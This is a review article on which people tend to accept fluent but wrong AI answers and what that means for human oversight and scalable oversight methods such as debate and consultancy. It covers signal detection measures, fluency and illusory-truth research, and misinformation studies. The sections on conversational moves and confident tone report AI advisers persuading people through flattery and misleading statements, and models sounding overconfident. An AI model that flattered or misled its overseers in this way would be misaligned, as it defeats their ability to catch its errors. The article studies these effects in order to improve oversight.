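# Who is most susceptible to fluent but wrong AI answers, and why it matters for oversight

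## What does it mean to be susceptible to a fluent but wrong answer, and how is it measured?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what an AI system produces and stepping in when the output is wrong or harmful. It depends on people noticing errors. Errors by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are hard to notice because a false answer can be as well written and confident as a true one. A fluent but wrong answer is false, but well written, confident and plausible to someone who does not know the truth.

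Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people often follow chatbots that argue for fluent but wrong answers. Some people follow them more than others. Susceptibility is a person's tendency to accept wrong AI answers, measured against how often that person accepts right ones. Overreliance is a narrower term for the act of following wrong AI advice.

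### What an overseer does

An overseer, or judge, is a person who evaluates AI output, either to train the system or to decide whether anyone should use what it produced.

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare a model's outputs, typically two answers to the same request, and mark the one they prefer. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more of what raters prefer. If raters like a false answer because it reads well, the training rewards the false answer. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the ways raters can introduce systematic error into training. In one of its examples, a model writes code for judges who cannot tell just from reading it whether it will run. Developers also use AI models as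 raters because human labels are expensive, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that machine labels can be brittle.

Once a system is in use, oversight looks more like inspection. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the output and intervene when they see a need. In the paper's radiology example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, a radiologist reviews the marks and makes the diagnosis, and a senior radiologist audits the results. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this kind of human oversight for high-risk systems.

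Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from the more demanding goal of intervening on wrong outputs while leaving right ones alone. A radiologist who overruled an AI tool on every scan would catch all its mistakes but make it worthless. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise calls oversight effective only if human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

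Rating and inspection both become harder when the system knows more than the person checking it. Similarly, a driver who has never seen the inside of a gearbox must still decide whether to accept a mechanic's recommendation to replace it. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let weaker judges supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. AISI describes the general idea as reducing a hard judgment to easier ones that people can make reliably. The driver, for example, could compare a cracked part with a sound one.

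In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before the judge and criticize each other's arguments. Supporters of debate hope that a layperson can follow an expert's criticism of a bad argument even if they couldn't have come up with it themselves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces debate to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, and consultancy to Michael and colleagues, who introduced it as a baseline for debate.

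In consultancy experiments, researchers usually have the consultant argue for the right answer in only half the cases, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate. The 50% rate also affects which people look like good judges, because of how judging performance is calculated.

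### Why counting accepted errors is not enough

Showing people wrong answers and counting how many they accept is not enough to measure susceptibility, because someone who rejects every answer would get a perfect score but make a poor overseer. Counting correct verdicts can instead give a high score to someone who accepts everything. If 95% of a system's answers are right, a person who approves them all without reading them is right 95% of the time.

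Signal detection theory avoids both problems. Psychologists have long used it to study tasks such as picking out a faint tone from background noise, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it to study people who look for faults in AI output. The theory assumes that each answer seems more or less right to the judge, who accepts every answer above some cut-off. Correct answers seem more right on average, but impressions vary, so the bell curves for correct and wrong answers overlap. Fluent but wrong answers lie in this overlap because they seem as right as many correct ones.

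Two numbers then describe the judge. Discrimination, written d' and read "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. Both come from the same pair of acceptance rates:

d' = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

c = −0.5 × [z(acceptance of right answers) + z(acceptance of wrong answers)]

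The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge with a d' of 0 accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A judge who accepts readily has a negative c, and one who tends to reject has a positive c.

Take two invented judges. Judge A accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and Judge B accepts 70% and 30%.

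| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers | 90% (z = 1.282) | 70% (z = 0.524) |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 60% (z = 0.253) | 30% (z = −0.524) |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.77 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts when 95% of answers are right | 87.5% | 70% |
| Correct verdicts when 50% of answers are right | 65% | 70% |

In a study that showed people only wrong answers, A would appear twice as susceptible as B. But the two tell right answers from wrong ones almost equally well, and A is just more likely to accept any answer. Whether that helps depends on how many of the answers are right. When 95% are right, A's share of correct verdicts is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 87.5%, compared with 70% for B. When only half are right, B does better, with 70% to A's 65%. They are equally accurate when 60% are right.

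B therefore does better in a consultancy experiment where the consultant is right half the time, while A does better in a workplace where the system is mostly reliable. The same person can look like a poor judge in the laboratory and a good one at work.

Counting correct verdicts is still a crude measure, because it treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are right. Judge A accepts 30 of the wrong answers and rejects 95 of the right ones, while judge B accepts 15 and rejects 285. B is the better choice only if accepting one wrong answer does more harm than rejecting about thirteen right ones, which is plausible for drug doses but much less so for dinner recipes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, accounts for such differences in harm by defining over-reliance as using a criterion too lenient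 for the stakes, so a judge can accept some wrong answers without over-relying.

Data from real decisions can also show people taking too little advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, from skin cancer diagnosis to the detection of fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people had first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These averages give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which means that people discriminated poorly between right and wrong advice and were also reluctant to take it. That reluctance lowered their accuracy, since the AI was on average more accurate than they were.

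Those figures leave out everyone who agreed with the AI from the start, including people who had already made the same mistake. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) instead let participants choose whether to consult a chatbot, and counted them as following it only on questions where they had opened the chat. Acceptance rates from two studies are comparable only if they are calculated over the same set of cases, and often they are not.

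Checking tasks also tend to contain few errors, so some people accept none of them, and the formula fails because z(0) is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends the standard correction, which adds one half to the count and one to the total. A judge who accepts none of four wrong answers then gets a rate of 0.5/5, or 10%. The corrected rate is still imprecise, since with only four wrong answers, changing one decision moves the raw rate by 25 percentage points. Papers may also differ in what they count as a hit. If a hit is a caught error rather than an accepted right answer, d' stays the same but c changes sign.

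A trait can affect discrimination (d'), the threshold (c), or both. People who enjoy working through arguments may find more of the flaws in them, which raises d', while people who dislike AI may reject more answers, right and wrong alike, which raises c and leaves d' unchanged. Both groups would accept fewer wrong answers, but only the first would be better overseers at every ratio of right to wrong answers. Researchers can distinguish the two effects only if their study includes right answers.

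### The traits and the scales that measure them

Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check and override a tempting first answer. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) to measure it. The best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is five cents. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) gave 4,407 people online a version with a drill and a hammer, and 67% gave the tempting answer while 26% got it right.

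Researchers have long disputed whether the CRT is more than a maths test. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* concluded that it measures calculation more than reflection. Meyer and colleagues, who included people from both sides of the dispute, compared an eight-question CRT with eight ordinary maths questions of similar difficulty. Scores on the two correlated strongly (0.75), but the CRT better predicted people's beliefs, their choices about risk and delay, and their answers to trick questions without numbers. The researchers then told participants which answers were wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, so some of the original errors came from not stopping to check. But participants still missed about half the questions, and a habit of checking would not have been enough to get those right.

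The CRT also has practical weaknesses. Many people have already seen the original questions, and a score based on only three questions is unreliable, as *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* points out. The test also doesn't measure how people respond to a chatbot's wrong answer and the argument that comes with it, because the wrong answers on the CRT come from the respondent's own intuition. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the CRT questions were the task the chatbot helped with, so the score could not serve as an independent measure of how reflective the person was.

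Need for cognition is the disposition to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. People rate how well a series of statements describes them. For example, agreeing that they avoid situations likely to call for deep thought lowers their score. The original scale used the 34 statements that best separated university teachers from assembly line workers, so it may reflect academics' idea of thinking. An 18-item form later became common, and Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018), in *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, cut it to six items with little loss of reliability. Scores correlate at about 0.22 with a measure of wanting to look good, so they probably reflect some flattering self-description. A person can also enjoy thinking hard without doing it well, or without keeping it up after reviewing many answers.

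Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to give it weight. A typical statement on the scale used to measure it is "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) presents a 13-item version of the scale, after 25 years of work on it. High scorers do better on a wide range of reasoning problems, often even after controlling for cognitive ability.

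Scores on this scale depend considerably on its wording. Religious respondents may read "beliefs" as their faith, while secular ones may think of something easier to give up. In one study, changing "belief" to "opinion" weakened the scale's correlation with religious belief from −0.42 to −0.20. A deeper problem is that the scale does not predict whether people avoid reasoning in favour of their own side, although avoiding it is close to the definition of the trait. Stanovich and Toplak call this a paradox. Evidently, people can agree that they ought to weigh contrary evidence without doing so. It is also hard to predict how open-mindedness would affect someone using a chatbot, because a person willing to reconsider might give up either a wrong answer or a right one.

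Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and psychologists measure it with timed reasoning tests. UK Biobank, a large British health study, uses a short test with 13 questions and a two-minute limit. *Aging and metabolism contribute separately to brain–body health* gives two sample questions. One is "Bud is to flower as child is to...?", with "adult" among the options. The other is the sequence 150, 137, 125, 114, 104, which continues with 95. Shaw and Nave gave their participants a test of the same length and time limit.

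The Biobank test may not measure fluid intelligence in the strict sense. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* calls it verbal-numerical reasoning instead, because scores barely fell with age in its sample, whereas fluid ability should decline. *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests* found the strongest correlations with tests of working memory and non-verbal reasoning, which fits the fluid intelligence label, but also found moderate correlations with vocabulary. The test is also noisy. *Genome-wide association study of cognitive functions and educational attainment in UK Biobank* reports a reliability of 0.62, where 1 is perfect. At that level, a true correlation of 0.40 with a perfectly measured quantity would appear as roughly 0.31, so studies using this test will tend to understate how much reasoning ability matters. Tests of this kind also don't measure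 knowledge of the subject at hand or willingness to spend effort on it.

Trust in AI is a person's stated belief that AI systems are reliable. The most widely used questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, has 12 statements, including "The system is dependable" and "The system is deceptive" (scored in reverse). McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* and reduced it to three statements about whether the respondent feels confident in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. Their participants read short descriptions of products such as a self-driving car or a shopping assistant, then reported their trust and whether they would use the product. Statistical models that included the trust scores explained 70% or more of the variation in participants' intention to use the products.

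Intention differs from behaviour, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Reliance is what a person actually does with the advice, and it can be higher or lower than their trust would suggest. A tired clerk with a deadline may approve the output of a system she thinks is poor, and an engineer may redo the calculations of a system he thinks highly of. High trust isn't a fault if the system is reliable. The questionnaire yields one rating for the whole system, but an overseer has to decide which individual answers to believe.

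The literature does not always distinguish trusting an adviser from being persuaded by it. Jones and colleagues write of people "trusting" an adviser a certain percentage of the time, but that percentage measures how often the adviser persuaded them. They also collected separate ratings of the adviser after the conversations. With both measures, researchers can test whether people who say they trust AI are the ones who follow it when it is wrong.

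These scales measure more than one underlying quality. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the correlations among trust in AI, need for cognition, fluid intelligence and the desire for definite answers ranged from −0.19 to 0.18. A person's score on one is therefore a poor predictor of their scores on the others, so a study that measures a single trait cannot stand in for studies of the others.

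## Why do fluent wrong answers persuade people?

In everyday use, fluency is a quality of text. Psychologists also speak of processing fluency, which is how easy it feels to take something in. The two usually go together because clear prose takes less effort to read. People tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth.

### Why ease feels like truth

Suppose someone reads that Osorno is in Chile and doesn't know whether it is. The sentence may be easy to read because it fits what they already know, because they have seen it before, or just because the print is clear. The reader notices the ease but often not its cause and, without better evidence, leans towards believing the claim. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024), people are more sensitive to such feelings than to their causes, so ease from an irrelevant source,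 such as clear print, can sway them too.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some statements were in blue or red, which were easy to read on the white screen, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students more often called a statement true when it was easy to read, although the colour had nothing to do with geography. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Later experiments with text contrast have found effects ranging from about that size to more than one standard deviation.

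Wording can have a similar effect. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people were more likely to believe a saying when it rhymed. They found "Birds of a feather flock together" more believable than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly", which means the same.

Psychologists have studied repetition more than anything else that makes a statement easy to process. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues, participants rated 40 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Some were false, such as the claim that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. In a second session, participants rated 20 of the same statements and 20 new ones, and they gave the repeated statements higher ratings, a result known as the illusory truth effect. The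 effect can persist even when people are told which statements are false. Begg and colleagues (1992) told people that every statement in a man's voice was true and every statement in a woman's voice was false, or the other way round. Participants later judged the "false" statements true more often than statements they had never heard.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that repetition raised ratings of truth by 0.37 standard deviations. At that size, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one roughly 60% of the time. The estimate was adjusted downward because small studies that found no effect seemed to be missing from the literature. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) found the effect immediately, a day, a week and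 a month after the first reading, with average ratings of 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated trivia statements up to 27 times, and belief rose with the number of repetitions.

Repetition makes claims more believable to almost everyone, though not reliably when the claims are extremely implausible. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which the effect persisted among people who knew the relevant facts, among people with a financial reason to be accurate, and across levels of cognitive ability. An effect this general cannot by itself explain why some people follow wrong AI answers more than others do. Those differences would have to come from what people do next, such as whether they stop to check.

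It is uncertain how far these experiments apply to chatbots, whose answers are usually new to the reader. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, found that the effect of ease of processing depends on whether the source of that ease suits the kind of judgment people are making. Ease also has more effect when it is unexpected, so consistently smooth writing may make a chatbot less persuasive than clear writing makes one page among many bad ones. The illusory truth effect also has a rival explanation, in which repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory until the claim seems coherent. If that is the main cause, we can learn less about polished prose from repetition experiments.

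### When fluency is a fair cue

Judging whether a statement is true by how easy it is to read may be reasonable. People seem to learn this habit from experience, since they can also learn to trust hard-to-read statements more. Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on statements that were obviously true or false, and the easy-to-read ones were always false. When participants then saw statements they could not judge from knowledge, they trusted the hard-to-read ones more.

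Reber and Unkelbach argue that ease and truth go together in ordinary life. A fact has one true version and countless false ones, so people should meet the true version more often. Speakers mostly say what they believe. True statements also fit together, and people find consistent statements easier to process. Their formal argument uses Bayes' theorem, which here gives the probability that a fluent statement is true:

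P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

They assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, so the fluency terms cancel, leaving P(true), the share of true statements among those a person has met. If that share is above one half, believing fluent statements is more accurate than guessing. In their example, 90% of the fluent statements are true and a person accepts 60% of them, so the person is right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4).

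The argument holds, but it gives an overseer little reassurance. The person in the example accepts 60% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones, so they can't tell the two apart (d' = 0). Accepting every statement would have been right 90% of the time. Under these assumptions, ease is a reason to trust statements in general, but it doesn't help identify the false ones.

Fluency helps people find errors only if wrong statements are less fluent than right ones. This is plausible for human writers, because it is hard to write well about something one does not understand. Suppose that 80% of a group's answers are right, and that 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones are well written. A well-written answer is then right 92% of the time, and a clumsy one only 36%. If a language model instead writes all the answers equally well, and 80% are still right, the quality of the writing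 no longer helps the reader tell which ones are wrong. On a harder topic, only 30% of the answers might be right, but they would all be just as well written.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes the same breakdown in terms of effort, since fluent text now takes much less to produce than it used to. In its experiment, 81 people with no other signals gave fluent false text an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78. The difference was not statistically significant. A sample of 81 could easily miss a modest ability to tell true text from false, but the averages don't suggest one.

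Readers often can't discount the polish of AI-written text, because they don't recognize that an AI wrote it. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts and found that people could not distinguish the output of six families of language model from human writing. Readers of research abstracts did no better in *LLM or Human?* (2026). One attributed an AI-written abstract to "a well educated researcher", and another blamed an AI for the "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in an abstract that a person had written.

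Fluency is, on average, a more reliable sign of a correct answer in better models because more of their fluent answers are right, but their remaining errors are no easier to see. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, reports that AI tools may be making fewer things up but still present their errors in polished, confident language. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the tools "plausibility engines" in the article.

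### What readers take from tone and length

Someone who can't check an answer can still look for signs that its author knows the subject, such as how sure it sounds, how long it is and how much detail it gives. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge AI answers from these signs. Its 301 participants read questions along with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All of these models are now old. Most participants didn't know enough to answer the academic questions without help.

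The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, a probability that is calculated from the model's output and not normally shown to users. They scored both by how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, and the participants between 59% and 60%, so little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful reached the participants. If the ratings follow bell curves, those scores correspond to a d' of about 1 for the models and about a third for the participants.

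Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions spread evenly across levels of model confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly, probably fewer than people expected. But the unusual difficulty of the questions does not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the models' answers were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People were more confident in answers that were worded confidently. They also trusted answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than answers with short ones (24 to 34 words), and trusted answers with no explanation least. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked right answers above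 wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, which is no real difference. The long explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two raised people's confidence.

When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where an answer's wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at judging which answers were right. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the correct one. An overseer who only needs to flag doubtful answers should benefit more from such wording. The researchers suspect that models sound too confident partly because training on human preferences rewards long, convincing explanations.

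### Why fewer people say "I don't know"

A ready answer can also change whether people think they know enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got six questions about small visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants also had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, on questions the researchers had designed to make it fail. For example, Monica drives a Toyota Aygo in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but the model said she drives a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflected her practical and resourceful nature.

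In one experiment with 310 people, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. In other experiments in the series, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% among participants with no money at stake. The researchers measured confidence in one experiment, where the average rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

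Some of the new errors, but not all, came from people who would otherwise have admitted ignorance. In the paper's third experiment, participants with no AI and no money at stake declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. With AI available, they declined 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong. About 30 points of the 47-point increase in errors match the fall in "I don't know" answers. The other 17 match a fall in correct answers, so some people must have abandoned answers they would have got right.

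Financial incentives helped a little. Other participants in the same experiment earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. With these incentives, people with access to AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without them. They declined 8% of the questions and got 16% right, while participants with the same incentives but no AI declined 41% and got 27% right. Showing the advice automatically instead of on request had much the same results.

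Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, since the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants couldn't have known that in advance, and asking a chatbot about a film is often reasonable. The experiments had no comparable set of right answers, so they can't show whether participants were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones or just accepted answers readily. They also don't isolate the effect of fluency, because no group received wrong advice in hesitant or clumsy prose. The researchers leave open whether people trusted the AI, felt that having an answer available made it easier to commit to one, or mistook fluency for knowledge.

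### Flattery and other conversational moves

A chatbot can respond to a person's doubts as well as present an answer. Jones and colleagues analysed 3,563 conversations in which an adviser, usually an AI system, argued for an assigned answer. They used a language model to label each conversation for 14 features, including flattery, mathematical argument and appeals to authority. They then examined which of the AI advisers' tactics were associated with persuading participants who had initially disagreed.

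The odds of persuasion were 1.55 times as high in conversations with flattery and 1.51 times as high in those with misleading statements. If 60% of people would otherwise be persuaded, odds 1.55 times as high would raise that to about 70%. Both associations remained when the researchers analyzed the features together. Appeals to authority, which appeared in only 6% of conversations, were associated with failed persuasion when analyzed alone but had no significant association with the outcome in the joint analysis. The result for misleading statements is less certain than the one for flattery because human raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

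These links are all correlational, so flattery may win people over, or a chatbot may flatter people who have already begun to agree. To make the second explanation less likely, Jones and colleagues looked only at the adviser's first message and adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. Flattery still predicted success, with odds 2.49 times as high. Resistance can also prompt flattery. Axios describes a Harvard study in which a model used more flattery and other persuasion the more consultants challenged its mistakes. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment that assigns flattery at random could establish that it changes people's minds.

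## Who believes plausible falsehoods when no AI is involved?

Psychologists were studying who falls for impressive-sounding nonsense and false news well before chatbots became common, and many hypotheses about AI users come from that work. The better studies in this large literature distinguish between how well people tell true claims from false ones (discrimination) and how readily they accept claims in general (the acceptance threshold). But participants mostly judged single sentences or news headlines, which differ from a chatbot's answers in several ways.

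### Sentences that only sound deep

The sentence "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" has no discernible meaning. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, collected such sentences from websites that string impressive words together at random. They asked 279 undergraduates to rate ten of them from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). Each student's average rating was their score on the Bullshit Receptivity scale. The mean score was 2.6, and 27% of students scored above 3, the rating labelled "fairly profound".

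Students who did better on a seven-question CRT found the sentences less profound, with a correlation of −0.33. A short vocabulary test predicted the ratings slightly better (−0.37). In a second study, with 187 adults, the correlation was −0.27 for fluid intelligence and a statistically insignificant −0.13 for need for cognition. These links are modest. If reflection and receptivity both follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.33 means about 61% of the more reflective half of a group also belong to its less receptive half, compared with 50% if there were no link.

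People might give low ratings because they notice that a sentence is empty, or because they are hard to impress. To find out which, Pennycook and colleagues added real motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain". Among 114 people, those who did better on reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers rated the nonsense lower (correlation −0.33) but not the real quotations (−0.12, not significant), which suggests they were better at telling the two apart. In a follow-up with 232 people, better reasoners rated both lower. The correlation between reasoning and the gap between the two ratings fell from 0.23 in the first study to 0.10 in the follow-up, which was not significant. The scale therefore probably measures both how well people spot empty sentences and how hard they are to impress. It also doesn't measure belief in falsehoods, because a meaningless sentence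 is neither true nor false.

### Lazy or motivated reasoning?

Pennycook and Rand (2019) argued in *Lazy, not biased* that people believe false news mainly because they don't stop to think. According to a competing theory, associated with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, people use their reasoning to defend what their political side believes, so good reasoners are especially good at convincing themselves of falsehoods that suit their politics. In support, Kahan and others found that Americans who score higher on analytic thinking are more divided along political lines about climate change and gun control.

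Two studies tested the two theories on a total of 3,446 Americans. Participants rated the accuracy of real and fabricated headlines, which looked like Facebook posts and included a source. One false headline meant to appeal to Democrats was about a court authorizing Donald Trump's removal, and one meant to appeal to Republicans claimed that Hillary Clinton had been drunk on election night. If reasoning serves partisanship, people with higher CRT scores should have been more likely to believe false headlines that suited their side. Clinton supporters with higher scores were instead less likely to believe them, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.20 in the two studies. The correlations for Trump supporters were weaker, at −0.08 (not significant) and −0.14. Overall, CRT scores correlated at 0.27 and 0.22 with the ability to tell real headlines from fake ones.

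Pennycook and Rand measured people's ability to judge headlines by subtracting belief in fake headlines from belief in real ones. This method can miss partisan bias, because someone who is readier to believe any headline that favours their party will believe more of both kinds, and the subtraction cancels the bias out. Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, describe a reanalysis of the same data by Batailler and colleagues, who used signal detection theory. More reflective people were still better at telling real headlines from fake ones, as measured by d'. But participants had a much lower threshold for accepting headlines that fitted their politics, and the size of this difference was unrelated to their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT).

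Gawronski, Ng and Luke then ran four experiments of their own with 2,423 participants, using political statements without sources. They defined partisan bias as the difference in threshold between congenial and uncongenial claims. This bias predicted belief in false claims more strongly and reliably than d' did. It was also unrelated to d', so people who were good at telling true claims from false ones could still be biased.

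Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, because a lack of reflection makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones, while partisanship shifts their threshold for accepting a claim. But accepting claims that favor their side more readily doesn't prove that people are protecting that side, because a claim may just seem more likely to someone when it fits what they already believe. In PsyPost's *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility*, Gawronski attributes the difference to overconfidence and people's failure to recognize the limits of their knowledge.

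*Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* (Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues, 2022) also found that reflection was only part of the explanation. The researchers gave 2,622 Americans ten real headlines and ten false ones written by GPT-2, an early language model. Actively open-minded thinking correlated most strongly with telling them apart (0.43), followed by political conservatism (−0.34), numeracy (0.25) and the Cognitive Reflection Test, or CRT (0.15). The CRT had only three questions and a reliability of 0.58, but correcting for measurement error raised its correlation only to 0.22.

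In the study by Roozenbeek and colleagues, people who endorse good standards of open-minded thinking tend to be better at telling true headlines from false ones. Roozenbeek and colleagues interpret this as evidence that myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when judging evidence, makes people susceptible. That goes further than their data allow, because Stanovich and Toplak describe a paradox in which people who score high on open-minded thinking are no better at avoiding this bias.

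### What the pooled experiments show

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) is the largest analysis to separate discrimination from the threshold. The researchers pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments of headlines. They fitted a single statistical model to the individual answers rather than averaging published results, which let them estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Participants were right 68% of the time and had no overall bias towards answering "true" or "false".

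A positive number in the table's last column means that people accepted more headlines of both kinds, which corresponds to a lower c.

| Factor | Effect on discrimination | Effect on readiness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Higher CRT score | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Older age | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | no clear effect | +0.10 |
| Republican rather than Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |
| Female rather than male | no clear effect | −0.07 |
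| Headline fits the reader's politics | no clear effect | +0.29 |
| Headline is familiar | no clear effect | +1.03 |

The familiarity estimates come from a separate analysis of only six studies. The effect sizes are only roughly comparable, because a difference in age is not equivalent to a difference in party.

People with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and more cautious about accepting headlines. Older people showed the same pattern, although other research has found that they share more false news than younger people. Sultan and colleagues warn that older people who take part in online studies may be unusually comfortable with technology. More educated people were not clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones, and were slightly more willing to accept headlines, whether true or false. In *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19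 around the world*, a survey in five countries, older people were less susceptible to false claims everywhere except Mexico, and more educated people were no less susceptible than others.

The difference between the parties may be due more to the news people see than to how well they reason. Sultan and colleagues cite evidence that false news tends to favour conservative positions and that Republicans see more articles from unreliable websites.

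The analysis also gives Kahan's theory some support. A headline's fit with people's politics affected their threshold more if they had high CRT scores (interaction estimate +0.16). Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is small, and because large studies with representative samples have not found it. It is still unclear whether reflection makes partisan bias worse, but the evidence that it improves discrimination is much stronger.

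Where researchers recruited participants mattered almost as much as reflection. People from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, discriminated better than people from Lucid, a survey platform, by 0.60. The difference could come from attentiveness, experience with such tasks or how each platform screens its members.

### Traits that predict discrimination but not the threshold

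In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2026) measured a wider range of traits, 15 in total, in two studies. One study was about political misinformation and the other about COVID-19 vaccine misinformation. The researchers asked whether each trait was linked to truth sensitivity (their term for d'), to the acceptance threshold or to myside bias, which here means a lower threshold for claims that fit one's views.

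In both studies, people with higher truth sensitivity scored higher on cognitive reflection and actively open-minded thinking. They scored lower on bullshit receptivity and on conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to believe in conspiracies. The threshold and myside bias also explained considerable variation in who believed false claims, but neither was robustly linked to any of the 15 traits.

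Questionnaires and reasoning tests may therefore help identify people who are good at telling true claims from false ones, but these particular tests would not identify people who accept claims too readily. The surest way to measure how readily someone accepts claims is to have them judge a set of true and false ones. Sultan and colleagues did find that reflective people were more cautious, but this effect was much smaller than the effect on telling true from false, and a single study could easily miss it.

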